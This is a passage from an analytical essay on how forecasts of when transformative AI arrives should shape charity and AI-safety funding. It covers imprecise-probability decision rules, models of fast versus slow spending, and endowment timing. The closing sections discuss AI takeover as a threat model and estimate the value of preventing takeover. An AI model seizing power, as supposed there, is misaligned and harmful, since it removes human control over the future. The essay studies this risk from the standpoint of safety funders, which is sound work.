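The endpoints also affect how the board hedges. With the range of 10% to 50% defended earlier, safety is worth 28 to 60 and slow investment 45 to 73. The worst-case rule still picks aid, and E-admissibility and maximality still permit all three programmes. But the split that minimises the largest shortfall changes from 53% safety and 47% aid, under the 30% to 70% range, to about 46% slow investment and 54% aid. A board that wants to use this rule should therefore try several plausible ranges before it commits to a hedge, since the choice of range can determine whether the hedge funds safety or slow investment.

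### When the rule permits everything

Permissive rules may leave the board without an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jon Williamson argued that this leads to paralysis. The encyclopedia's own view is that imprecise probabilities are supposed to represent a lack of preference, so it isn't a flaw in the theory.

Under maximality, the board can have no preference between aid and safety without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, any small improvement to aid would make it prefer aid. But when aid rises from 55 to 56, the board may still choose any of the three programmes. DiGiovanni points out that some research is worth less as a result. A study that moved the range from 30–70% to 33–73% would be informative about AI, but the same three programmes would remain permissible.

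DiGiovanni suggests choosing among the permitted options on other grounds, such as duties to stop ongoing moral atrocities. Levi's complete rule also has a second step that depends on a person's values. A board could use E-admissibility to draw up a shortlist and then apply the worst-case rule, which here would select aid. Another board might give priority to preventing catastrophes and select safety. It could defend that choice only as one that the forecasts allow, since they don't favour it over the other two.

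### Cluelessness about long-run effects

Some philosophers have used imprecise probabilities to argue that donors may be unable to rank even very different charities. Hilary Greaves considered the indirect effects of bed nets. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or may reduce it because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. A larger population could damage the environment but also produce more inventions. Greaves suggested that when evidence is this mixed, a rational person might hold a set of probability distributions instead of one.

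Mogensen applies the idea to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets, and Make-A-Wish. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on each wish for a critically ill child. The direct benefits favour bed nets, but Mogensen thinks that indirect effects on the distant future matter far more. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Nobody knows whether bed nets raise or lower the risk even that slightly. Some reasonable probability distributions therefore favour Make-A-Wish, so under maximality an impartial donor needn't prefer bed nets.

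Mogensen expects similar results for GiveWell's other top charities, and doubts that the evidence for projects aimed directly at the long-term future is good enough to help. He admits that there is no accepted theory of how wide a person's range of probabilities should be, so his argument relies on intuition. He doesn't claim that maximality is correct, only that nobody has given a good enough reason to reject it.

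DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that people can't even conceive of many of the futures that matter. He argues that if donors allowed for this, their expected values would be too imprecise to compare strategies.

Greaves allowed that the ordinary approach of estimating the probabilities as well as possible and choosing the option with the highest expected value might be correct. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, contrasts this with Mogensen, who calls the approach the "Naïve Response". In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Lewis argues that exact forecasts of hard political questions do better than chance, so similar guesses about which actions do more good should be better than nothing. DiGiovanni answers that success in forecasting geopolitics is weak evidence about forecasts of the distant future,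 where small errors in probability can reverse a conclusion.

Uncertainty about the arrival date is a smaller problem than cluelessness. In the three-programme table, the trustees disagree only about p, and evidence could narrow its range enough to settle the choice. Cluelessness concerns the payoffs, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on p. Suppose they agree on 60%, where safety is worth 68 and aid 55. If unknown long-run effects could independently add or subtract up to 6 units for each programme, safety would still be ahead by at least 1. If they could add or subtract up to 7, neither programme would be ahead in every case, and maximality would permit both. Mogensen believes that long-run effects are far larger than direct ones. If so, maximality may permit the board to choose almost anything, whatever it learns about the date.

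A board that cares only about the next few decades can mostly ignore this argument when it values aid. The argument is harder to ignore for safety work, because much of the case for that work is that it could prevent a catastrophe with very long-lasting effects. DiGiovanni's example is a campaign to pause AI development. A pause could give safety researchers more time, or it could hold back careful developers while reckless ones catch up. For such a programme, the board could settle the choice with a range of 45% to 70% only if it were also confident that the programme does more good than harm.

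### Belief and plausibility

In a CSET brief, Lohn proposes that experts on AI risk give a belief and a plausibility, not just a probability. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose a die has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. Its plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might have stars too. Someone who judged by the visible sides alone would give a probability of 1/3.

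An expert's view then consists of three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn converts these into a probability by dividing the certainty that it will happen by the sum of the two certainties. The result is 25% for an expert with 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and also for one with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. But the first expert claims to have strong evidence that the event won't happen, while the second has almost no evidence either way.

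Lohn describes two rules for combining experts' estimates, and they give different results for the board's forecasters. Suppose the forecasters at 30% and 70% both claim no ignorance. Multiplying their probabilities gives 21% for agreement on early arrival, 21% for agreement on late arrival and 58% for conflict. Dempster's rule divides the conflict in proportion to the two agreement figures, so belief in early arrival and its plausibility are both 50%, the same as the simple average. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 21% and a plausibility of 79%.

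Neither rule suits AI forecasts very well, because both assume that the experts' evidence is independent, and AI forecasters often rely on the same data. Lohn acknowledges that the available techniques can give strange and varied results, and warns that belief and plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* says that sets of probabilities can, to some extent, represent such measures. If the board treated 21% and 79% as the ends of a range, it would still need one of the choice rules above. Under the worst-case rule it would again choose aid, and maximality would again permit all three programmes.

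The method's questions may be more useful to a board than its arithmetic. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is that something will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. Two forecasters who both give 30% for early arrival could answer very differently. If one of them has little evidence either way, the board has more reason to expect that forecast to change, and to avoid commitments it couldn't reverse.

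## Health and animal welfare programmes that pay quickly or slowly

The three-programme table treated immediate aid as a single programme, worth 55 whenever AI arrives. But health and animal welfare programmes differ in how quickly they do good, and some could lose most of their value if AI arrives early. Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (2022) argues that funders should take this into account. "Neartermists" here means people who work on or donate to global health or animal welfare.

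Cook sorts programmes into fast and slow. Fast programmes, such as pain relief medicine or payments that get people to eat fewer animal products only while they are being paid, help at once and have little effect afterwards. Slow programmes, such as schooling that raises a child's later earnings or a law that protects farm animals, also help in the first year but keep helping for many more.

Most of the best programmes are slow, and they rank highly because of benefits that come years later. If only the first year counted, some fast programmes would probably do better. A funder who knew that AGI was a year away, and that slow programmes would do no good after it arrived, should therefore spend everything on fast ones. Funders may never know this, but one who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving next year should still spend more on fast programmes than one who thinks the chance is 10%.

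### Cook's spending model

In Cook's model, the funder's money earns interest, and each year the funder chooses how much to spend on each kind of programme. Fast spending does good in that year only. Slow spending adds to a stock of benefits, B, which does good every year while it gradually wears away. Both have diminishing returns. The best schedule is the one with the highest total, over all years t, of

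(fast benefits in year t + B in year t) × P(no AGI by year t) × a discount for other risks

A further term covers the chance that the funder gets a year's warning of AGI and spends all the remaining money on fast programmes.

The first example uses a forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. It assumes that, before any allowance for AGI, the best fast programmes do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. It also assumes that capital grows by 5% a year, the discount for other risks is 3%, and the chance of a year's warning is 50%. The second example changes only the forecast, to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and the best schedule then spends more on fast programmes. Even in the first example, some of the spending on fast programmes is unrelated to AI and occurs because the best slow opportunities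 run out.

These forecasts date from July 2022, when 2030 was about eight years away. It is now four years away, so a funder who accepts a 2030 median today has much less time than the funder in Cook's short case. Cook also warned that the model was sensitive to its inputs and served as an illustration, not a tool for decisions.

The plan to spend everything after a warning of transformative AI drew the sharpest criticism. Jackson Wagner wrote that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder to foresee such a change and buy quick relief instead of trying to influence it. Cook agreed in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025) that dumping money at the last minute is a bit silly, but still thought it reasonable to spend faster and save less. Wagner's objection matters most to funders who are free to pay for AI safety work, since a health foundation with a fixed remit still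 has to choose between fast and slow programmes.

### The arrival date as a discount rate

A simpler calculation shows how much the date matters. Suppose a slow programme does 1 unit of good a year at first, and this fades by 4% a year, so that after t years it is e^(−0.04t). Suppose also that AI arrives at a constant hazard h, meaning that the chance it hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−ht). If the benefits stop at arrival, the expected benefit at time t is the product of the two, e^(−(0.04 + h)t). Adding this up over all future time gives

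value of the slow programme = 1/(0.04 + h)

The hazard therefore works exactly like an extra discount rate. A median wait of M years corresponds to a hazard of ln(2)/M, or about 0.693/M. Counting from the start of 2027, a median arrival date at the end of 2030 means a wait of four years, which gives a hazard of about 17% a year and makes the programme worth 4.7. A median at the end of 2070 means a wait of 44 years, a hazard of 1.6% and a programme worth 17.9. If AI never arrived, the programme would be worth 25.

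Charity evaluators already use discount rates that allow for some risk of upheaval. In 2022 GiveWell's rate was 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for events that might stop the benefits from appearing, such as a catastrophe or a major change in the economy. OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, argued that this allowance was too low. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had recently given a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, which implied a 3.8% chance of such an event each year from AI alone. By the same arithmetic, Ord's median of 2038 now implies about 5.6% a year. Raising GiveWell's total rate from 4% to 7% would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45%.

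Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell’s discount rate*, which GiveWell commissioned in 2023, found the 1.4% roughly in line with other organisations' estimates, including estimates of existential risk between 0.1% and 2.3%. Using existential risk as a benchmark probably sets the figure too low, because AI could also make a programme's benefits irrelevant by transforming the economy without threatening anyone's survival.

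### Choosing between a fast and a slow programme

Now suppose that a fast programme with the same cost does 5 units of good immediately.

| Programme | Value if the median wait is 4 years | Value if it is 44 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 5 | 12.9 |
| Slow | 4.7 | 17.9 | 0.3 |

To maximise expected value, a funder who trusts the four-year median should choose the fast programme, which is slightly better, and one who trusts the 44-year median should choose the slow programme, which is much better. The two programmes are equal at a median wait of about 4.3 years, or spring 2031. The fast programme's small advantage depends on its delivering all its benefits immediately. If its 5 units came evenly over the first year, AI might arrive before some of them, and its expected value would fall to about 4.6, below that of the slow programme.

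If the two medians are the states and the funder can pay for only one programme, minimax regret selects the slow one. If the budget is divisible and returns are constant, the rule allocates about 98% to the slow programme and 2% to the fast one.

Maximising expected value leads to nearly the same choice, because the slow programme has the higher expected value unless the funder is about 98% sure of the four-year median. If the funder gives that forecast a 90% chance of being right, and the 44-year median 10%, the slow programme has an expected value of about 6.

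That calculation averages the programme's *values* under the two forecasts. At even odds, this gives the slow programme a value of 11.3, whereas averaging the hazards first would give only 7.4. In a companion post, *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, OscarD made the general case for using a probability distribution over discount rates instead of a single rate.

The result is so lopsided partly because 5 is very close to the slow programme's value under the early forecast. If the fast programme were worth 8, minimax regret would give it a quarter of the budget. Another reason is that the states here are forecasts, each covering many possible dates. Even the four-year forecast leaves a one-in-four chance that AI arrives more than eight years from now. If the states were single dates, from arrival in one year to no arrival at all, the slow programme's value would range from about 1 to 25. Minimax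 regret would then give about 17% of the budget to the fast programme, even at its original value of 5.

### Do the benefits end when AI arrives?

Cook assumed that slow programmes do no good after transformative AI arrives, because by then everyone might be living in abundance or dead. Under the four-year median, this assumption removes about 20 of the slow programme's 25 units. If the slow programme still delivered even 2% of those units, it would beat the fast one under both forecasts.

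Some benefits would probably survive the arrival of transformative AI. Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* argues that the transition may be long and uneven, and that inventing a solution is often only part of solving a problem. For example, excellent HIV treatments already exist, but political decisions in the United States have removed much of the funding and infrastructure that delivered them. Similarly, if AI designed a malaria vaccine, it could still take years to reach every child at risk.

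For health programmes, the answer also depends on the kind of benefit. Deworming is valuable largely because it may raise earnings many years later, which would matter less if AI had made poor countries rich by then. Saving a life could become more valuable, because the person might live long enough to benefit from the future described in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which AI cures all diseases and reverses ageing.

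Cleo Nardo used invented numbers to compare saving a five-year-old from malaria with giving cash to poor families. Nardo assumed that superintelligence, if it arrives, will do so in 50 years and let people live for 1,000 years at 1,000 times today's welfare. With no chance of superintelligence, cash does about 2.5 times as much good as saving the child. The two are equal at a chance of roughly 25%, and at 50% saving the child does about twice as much good as cash.

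That result holds only if the child lives to share in the gains, so a funder of life-saving programmes needs a view on both when transformative AI will arrive and how well its arrival will go.

If the goal is to keep people alive until transformative AI arrives, cheaper and less durable treatments might also become worthwhile. A commenter replying to Cook suggested HIV therapy that is affordable for a year but not for a lifetime, or much cheaper bed nets that wear out after a year, but hadn't checked the costs.

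### Animal welfare pledges and laws

Animal welfare funders face the same question about company pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and West (2025) advise giving almost no weight to effects after AI transforms the world, unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. One existing estimate, for the charity Anima International in Poland, assumed that pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. An alternative that allows for AI, which Lizka and West call oversimplified, gives nine years.

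Lewis Bollard, a grantmaker in farm animal welfare, thought this went too far. In a reply, he listed six possible outcomes by 2050 and asked whether McDonald's cage-free policy would still matter in each. The policy wouldn't matter if no physical humans remained, if people ate completely different food, or if they no longer wanted McDonald's. It might if McDonald's survived radical change, if AI proved no more disruptive than the internet, or if AGI never came. Bollard saw no obvious reason to think the first three more likely than the others.

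In the last two outcomes, transformative AI hasn't arrived, so they don't show what would survive its arrival. The hazard rate already allows for that possibility, and a funder who counted it again would overstate what survives. The remaining case is that McDonald's outlasts a radical change. West replied that companies had already used a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, and would have a much better one after such an upheaval. Michael St Jules raised the separate problem that people might become so rich that they would pay for cage-free eggs anyway, in which case the pledge would add nothing even if McDonald's kept it.

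Laws may last longer than pledges, but that isn't always good for animals. Lizka and West think parts of American law are unusually likely to survive, including rules under which the government buys surplus farm products. Such rules could keep animal farming going after people stopped wanting the meat. West adds that a well-meant ban on altering animals' genes could prevent farmers from breeding animals that feel less pain. The 2% needed to make the slow programme competitive is small, but the fast programme would stay ahead under the early forecast if the harmful effects after arrival were likely to outweigh the good ones.

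Many animal programmes also take time to start working. If AI has a constant hazard and a median wait of M years, a delay of d years multiplies a programme's value by 2^(−d/M). A two-year delay reduces the value by 29% under the four-year median and 3% under the 44-year one. Hazo's *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (2025) compares these delays. New stunning equipment can spare animals pain at slaughter as soon as a plant installs it, while converting a farm to cage-free production can take months or years. Beef cattle in the United States live for 18 to 22 months, so persuading people to eat less beef may take about that long to reduce the number of cattle.

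A programme that starts quickly isn't necessarily fast in Cook's sense. The Shrimp Welfare Project gives stunners to shrimp producers and usually has one working six to eight months after an agreement. But Vasco Grilo, replying to Lizka and West, assumed that each stunner helps for ten years, and calculated that ignoring benefits more than five years after the donation would remove about two thirds of the value. Hazo suggests that the animal movement might do better to see itself as betting that transformative AI will arrive later. Based on the regret figures above, that bet is reasonable for programmes whose value without AI is several times that of the fast alternative.

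### What health charities and funders have done

Some people who run health programmes see no reason to consider when transformative AI will arrive. In August 2022, a worker at the Against Malaria Foundation gave a personal reply to the forum question *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?* (freedomandutility, 2022). The worker said that AGI timelines didn't matter to the daily job of making bed net distributions more efficient and transparent, because AGI couldn't yet help with it. The foundation did follow developments in vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through wild mosquitoes.

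This seems right for the person distributing the nets. It is also nearly right for the donor, because a net lasts only about three years. Even under the four-year median, about 78% of a net's expected protection comes before transformative AI arrives, compared with 98% under the 44-year median. Poor countries may also feel the effects of AI some years after rich ones, which would reduce the loss further. The reply is less helpful to a donor choosing between nets and a programme whose benefits are spread over 30 years.

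In July 2026, the major funder Coefficient Giving announced that it would raise its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from a planned $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The main reason was that it expected much more money for global health in future, from its main donors and from others. A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if the world navigates it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for such giving. By this second reason, shorter timelines favour spending a fixed health budget sooner.

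That decision is about when to spend, and it doesn't imply a move from slow programmes to fast ones. Coefficient Giving chose GiveWell's recommendations partly because they are easy to scale up. They include flour fortification and vaccination, whose benefits can last for many years. It is also hard to separate the effect of AI forecasts on the decision from other reasons for spending faster, because the expected donations depend on the value of very volatile assets.

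Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on global health and transformative AI, also from 2026, says that the vast majority of the funder's work on health, science and economic growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI. It offers $10 million to $30 million for projects that do focus on it, including research on whether cost-effectiveness estimates should give health a different weight relative to income. It also suggests some slow investments that could become more valuable if transformative AI arrives early. If AI discovers new treatments quickly, poorer countries will need the capacity to test and approve them, which takes years to build.

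## How fast to spend an endowment for AI safety

Funders who have settled on AI safety still have to decide how much of their endowment to spend each year. Money they save earns a return, so it can buy more later, but transformative AI may arrive before they spend it. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model to find the best spending schedule. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

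### How the model works

A single funder holds all the money for AI safety and buys two things with it. "Research" covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. "Influence" is the degree of control over how companies develop AI, gained through personal connections or policy. With Cook's best-guess inputs, the funder's three stocks change each year as follows:

- **Capital** grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually, minus whatever the funder spends.
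- **Research** grows by (research spending)^0.3, while about 3% of the existing stock becomes irrelevant.
- **Influence** grows in proportion to (influence spending)^0.2 and fades with a half-life of about 2.8 years. It gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, but cheaper for a funder who already has some.

Because the exponents are small, returns diminish quickly within a year. Doubling one year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, so a sum spread over several years buys more research than the same sum spent in one year.

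Research and influence together make up preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The best schedule has the highest total, over all years t, of

P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(success, given preparedness in year t) × a 2% annual discount for other risks

Money left over when AGI arrives has no value. The table shows the best average share of capital to spend per year over 2022–2030.

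| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is due in 2030, but slower if it is due on one of the later dates. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. When the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat lower part of the curve, where a little more preparedness hardly helps. A funder with decades left can save until it can afford to reach the steep part, but one with eight years can't wait that long.

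Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% in the medium-difficulty case with a median AGI arrival date of 2030, and by less than 2% in the hard case with a median of 2050. The summary on the research institute's page gives a gain of 15% to 50% over the community's projected spending, while the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* gives 5% to 35%, which fits the detailed results better. The gain over spending each year's interest was smaller, generally 5% to 15%.

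The growth rate of capital is one of the least certain inputs. Cook based the 20% growth rate on an estimate that money in the effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, had grown from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. That total included the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Without his fortune, growth would have been about 7% a year. Lower growth reduced the best spending rate in the model, but it stayed above the community's actual rate.

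Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges instead of fixing them. The best constant spending rate was then 4% to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. These numbers are rough because Cook used few samples, but they are far below 35%. Only a funder who is fairly sure that transformative AI will arrive early can use this model to justify spending a third of its capital every year.

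### Why Dickens's model spends more slowly

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), Michael Dickens found lower optimal spending rates, no more than 5% a year even with an aggressive forecast. If the median forecast for transformative AI is ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% a year after that. With a median around 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for the first 50 years.

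The models differ most in what they assume about money left when AGI arrives. In Dickens's model, a funder who survives the arrival of AGI can spend the remaining capital on other good things, and the benefit is the logarithm of that capital. Every dollar spent on safety therefore reduces this benefit, even if AGI arrives tomorrow. In an earlier version of Dickens's model, only survival mattered. The funder spent a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions spent everything. So the assumption about leftover money probably accounts for much of the gap between 5% and 35%.

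The models also differ in how money becomes research. Dickens assumed that preventing catastrophe takes some unknown amount of research and that money turns into research instantly, at any scale, so a funder who waits can catch up in a single decade at no extra cost. In Cook and Corlouer's model, catching up is expensive because returns diminish within each year. Their funder spends faster even though they assume 20% growth, which should favour saving.

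A foundation that would give its leftover money to other causes is closer to Dickens's case, while a fund that can pay only for AI safety is closer to Cook and Corlouer's. Two boards with the same forecast could therefore reasonably choose very different spending rates.

### What planning for the wrong date costs

In December 2022, Cook used the model to measure how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong forecast. The two forecasts were one with a median of 2027 and the Metaculus forecast of the time, which had a median of 2039. Cook found the best spending schedule for each, then calculated how well it would do if the other forecast were right. The table gives the discounted probability of success, with the loss relative to the best schedule in brackets.

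| Schedule | If the 2027 forecast is right | If the 2039 forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Built for 2027 | 0.213 (no loss) | 0.127 (26% loss) |
| Built for 2039 | 0.178 (16% loss) | 0.172 (no loss) |

Cook reported the gains from correcting a mistake. Moving from 0.178 to 0.213 is a gain of about 20%, and moving from 0.127 to 0.172 is a gain of about 35%. A gain of g from correcting a mistake corresponds to a loss of g/(1 + g) from making it, so a 35% gain corresponds to a loss of 0.35/1.35, or 26%.

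The worse mistake is therefore to plan for 2027 when the 2039 forecast is right. The summary of Cook's post, the source of the 40% and 20% quoted at the outset, wrongly attributes the larger gain to people who switch from the later forecast to the earlier one. The probabilities in the body of the post show the opposite, as does Cook's comment that people who are very confident in short timelines have more to gain, so the summary's labels appear to be swapped.

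A second version of the model tracks a group's capacity, such as people, skills and trust, instead of its money. In this version, the gains from correction are just under 20% and just over 45%, so the losses are 16% and 32%. The larger loss again comes from planning for 2027.

A funder who had to choose one of the two schedules using minimax regret would pick the one built for 2039, because its largest shortfall is smaller (0.035 versus 0.045). Maximizing expected value leads to the same choice unless the funder gives the 2027 forecast more than a 56% chance of being right, or 77% in the capacity version.

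A funder can also build a spending schedule for a mixture of the two forecasts, in which case small errors in the weights hardly matter. Cook found almost no gain from correcting a credence by less than 10 percentage points. Near the best schedule, the loss usually grows with the square of the error. If that held exactly here, an error of 10 points would cause a hundredth of the loss from an error of 100 points, or about 0.3% instead of 26%.

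This limits the value of better forecasts for spending decisions. If the two forecasts are equally likely, the schedule built for 2039 has an average success probability of 0.175. A funder who could find out which forecast was right would average 0.1925, or 10% more. (The true gain is probably smaller, because a schedule built for both possibilities should do better than 0.175.) Cook and Corlouer found that 10% more starting money raised the chance of success by about 5%, and 50% more raised it by 22%. Settling the dispute completely might therefore be worth as much as a fifth more capital, but a study that moved the odds from 50% to 55% would be worth almost nothing.

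These losses depend on Cook's guesses about the inputs, and Cook expected smaller gains once those inputs were treated as uncertain too. The calculation also assumes that the funder follows the wrong schedule to the end, whereas a real funder would notice at some point in the 2030s that AGI hadn't arrived.

### The newer case for saving

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, takes a simpler approach and recommends much faster spending. In this model, money is worthless after the "singularity", and a donor who knew the date would give the same amount every year until then. That is 20% of starting wealth a year if five years are left, or 10% if ten are left. A donor who thinks the two equally likely should apply each plan to half the money, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for five more. With a median of seven years and a realistic spread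 of dates, the donor gives about 20% of starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that.

This model leaves out investment returns, and a commenter objected that funds specialising in AI might earn 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that a few years of exceptional returns are no reason to expect more, and usually assumes 5% after inflation. The dispute matters because the expected return affects whether to save or spend. Suppose a dollar buys as much next year as this year, but nothing after AI arrives. If h is the chance of arrival within the year and r is the return, saving for a year is better than spending now only when (1 + r)(1 − h) is greater than 1. With a 20% chance of arrival, the return has to exceed 25%. With a 5% return, the chance of arrival has to be below about 5%.

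In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that money will not lose its value when AGI arrives, and that philanthropists should spend most of theirs during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. By then, investments might have grown 10 to 100 times, and donors could hire AI workers instead of searching for scarce people. Cook and Corlouer assumed nearly the opposite. In the version of their model with a last-minute warning of AGI, doubling research spending after the warning produces only about 4% more research.

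MacAskill's draft figure was for a large donor to spend 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. In Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), Carol N proposed 30% to 50%, or roughly 9% to 15% a year. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as fast as that of a donor who saves. In Carol N's example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the larger sum will be 1% of the total.

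That argument assumes that impact depends on a donor's share of all funding, which seems roughly right if the best opportunities are limited. Cook and Corlouer's model has only one funder, so it can't capture this effect. Carol N adds that new organisations take time to grow and donors need practice, and that high returns can't speed up either. MacAskill partly shares this worry, and also favours spending now on whatever would let donors give more effectively later.

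### When one of the dates is a year away

Cook's two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039, are now out of date. The 2027 forecast put roughly half its probability before the start of 2027, and the 2039 forecast put less than a quarter there. Someone who gave them even odds in 2022 should have lowered the probability of the 2027 forecast to between 33% and 40%, based only on the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. Other evidence since then has favored the 2027 forecast.

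A funder today might still think that AI could arrive at the end of either 2027 or 2039, which are one year and 13 years from the start of 2027. If the funder gives those dates even odds, then under Dickens's rule the funder would spend 54% of the money in the first year and about 4% of the original sum in each of the next 12. The table compares this plan with two others, using Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 for research and ignoring interest and fading. One unit is the research that the whole endowment would buy in a single year.

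| Plan | New research by the end of 2027 | New research by the end of 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything in 2027 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dickens's rule at even odds | 0.83 | 5.3 |
| Equal amounts over 13 years | 0.46 | 6.0 |

Spending everything at once does very badly if AI arrives in 2039. Dickens's rule also hedges against early arrival, but it loses much less research if AI arrives late. Compared with equal spending, it produces 11% less research in the late case and 79% more in the early case. Equal spending still produces slightly more research on average (3.2 units against 3.1), so the hedge makes sense only if a unit of research is worth more when AI arrives early.

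Even the best spending schedule can't do much in a single year. The field already has a stock of research, so producing 79% more new research increases the total by far less than 79%. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that, with the shortest credible timelines, many preparations may not mature in time. A funder who had planned for 2039 would therefore lose less by not rushing now than the 16% in Cook's table suggests. A funder who rushes and is wrong will find out within about a year, but can't get the money back.

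*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and work on more capable AI during this final stretch. At full speed, the company goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Raising the safety share from 5% to a constant 14.8%, by taking computing power from customers, cuts the risk to 57.7%. Starting at 25.8% and later dropping back to 5% has the same effect on customers but cuts the risk to 52.1%, because safety knowledge gained early reduces the risk for the rest of the period.

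This counts against saving until the last moment, but Gan's result could reverse if safety research became much more productive as AI improved. In the baseline, productivity would have to rise more than 3.16-fold over the 18 months, and even that might not be enough. MacAskill and Davidson's AI workers might raise productivity that much. Gan (2026) adds in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that later research has less time to become outdated, but that waiting leaves people unprotected against earlier dangers.

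Gan also uses minimax regret to choose a constant allocation when nobody knows how safety research works, testing it against 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the risk under the chosen allocation is within 0.28 percentage points of the risk under the best allocation Gan tested for that case. Where safety research does speed up AI, the regret is much larger, reaching 5.9 points in one of the main cases.

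## Which arrival date AI safety work should prepare for

However fast a funder spends, it still has to choose between projects that suit different arrival dates. A plan built around today's safety techniques suits an early arrival, while building a safety research community in China or backing a candidate for a junior political office helps mainly if transformative AI arrives much later.

The most likely date isn't always the best one to prepare for, because the same effort may achieve more at another date. *Leverage* is how much good a unit of effort does if a given date turns out to be the true one. The usual rule multiplies the two:

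priority of a date = probability of the date × leverage at that date

Even if transformative AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2035 as in 2027, work aimed at 2027 should come first if its leverage is more than twice as high.

### Preventing takeover or improving what follows

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill estimate part of this leverage in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from Forethought dated January 2026. They consider three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without people: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Their estimates leave out how likely each date is.

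Their scale, which a footnote to the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, spells out, gives 0 to a future in which AI takes over and 1 to the best achievable future. If P is the chance of avoiding a takeover and V is the value of the future without one, the expected value of the future is P × V. Safety work can raise either number:

- **Takeover impact** is the increase in P, multiplied by V. Research that stops AI systems from seizing power works this way.
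- **Trajectory impact** is the increase in V, multiplied by P. An example is preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

People who want to focus on early dates often argue that takeover risk is higher then, so there is more of it to reduce. But V matters too, because preventing a takeover is worth less if the surviving world is likely to go badly anyway.

### What a future without takeover is worth

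Taylor and MacAskill each estimated V by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on the earlier steps having gone well.

| Probability of | Taylor (2027, 2035, 2045) | MacAskill (2027, 2035, 2045) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
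| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or cooperation | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| **Value of the future without takeover** | **0.21, 0.27, 0.14** | **0.044, 0.068, 0.043** |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but the order of the dates stays the same.)

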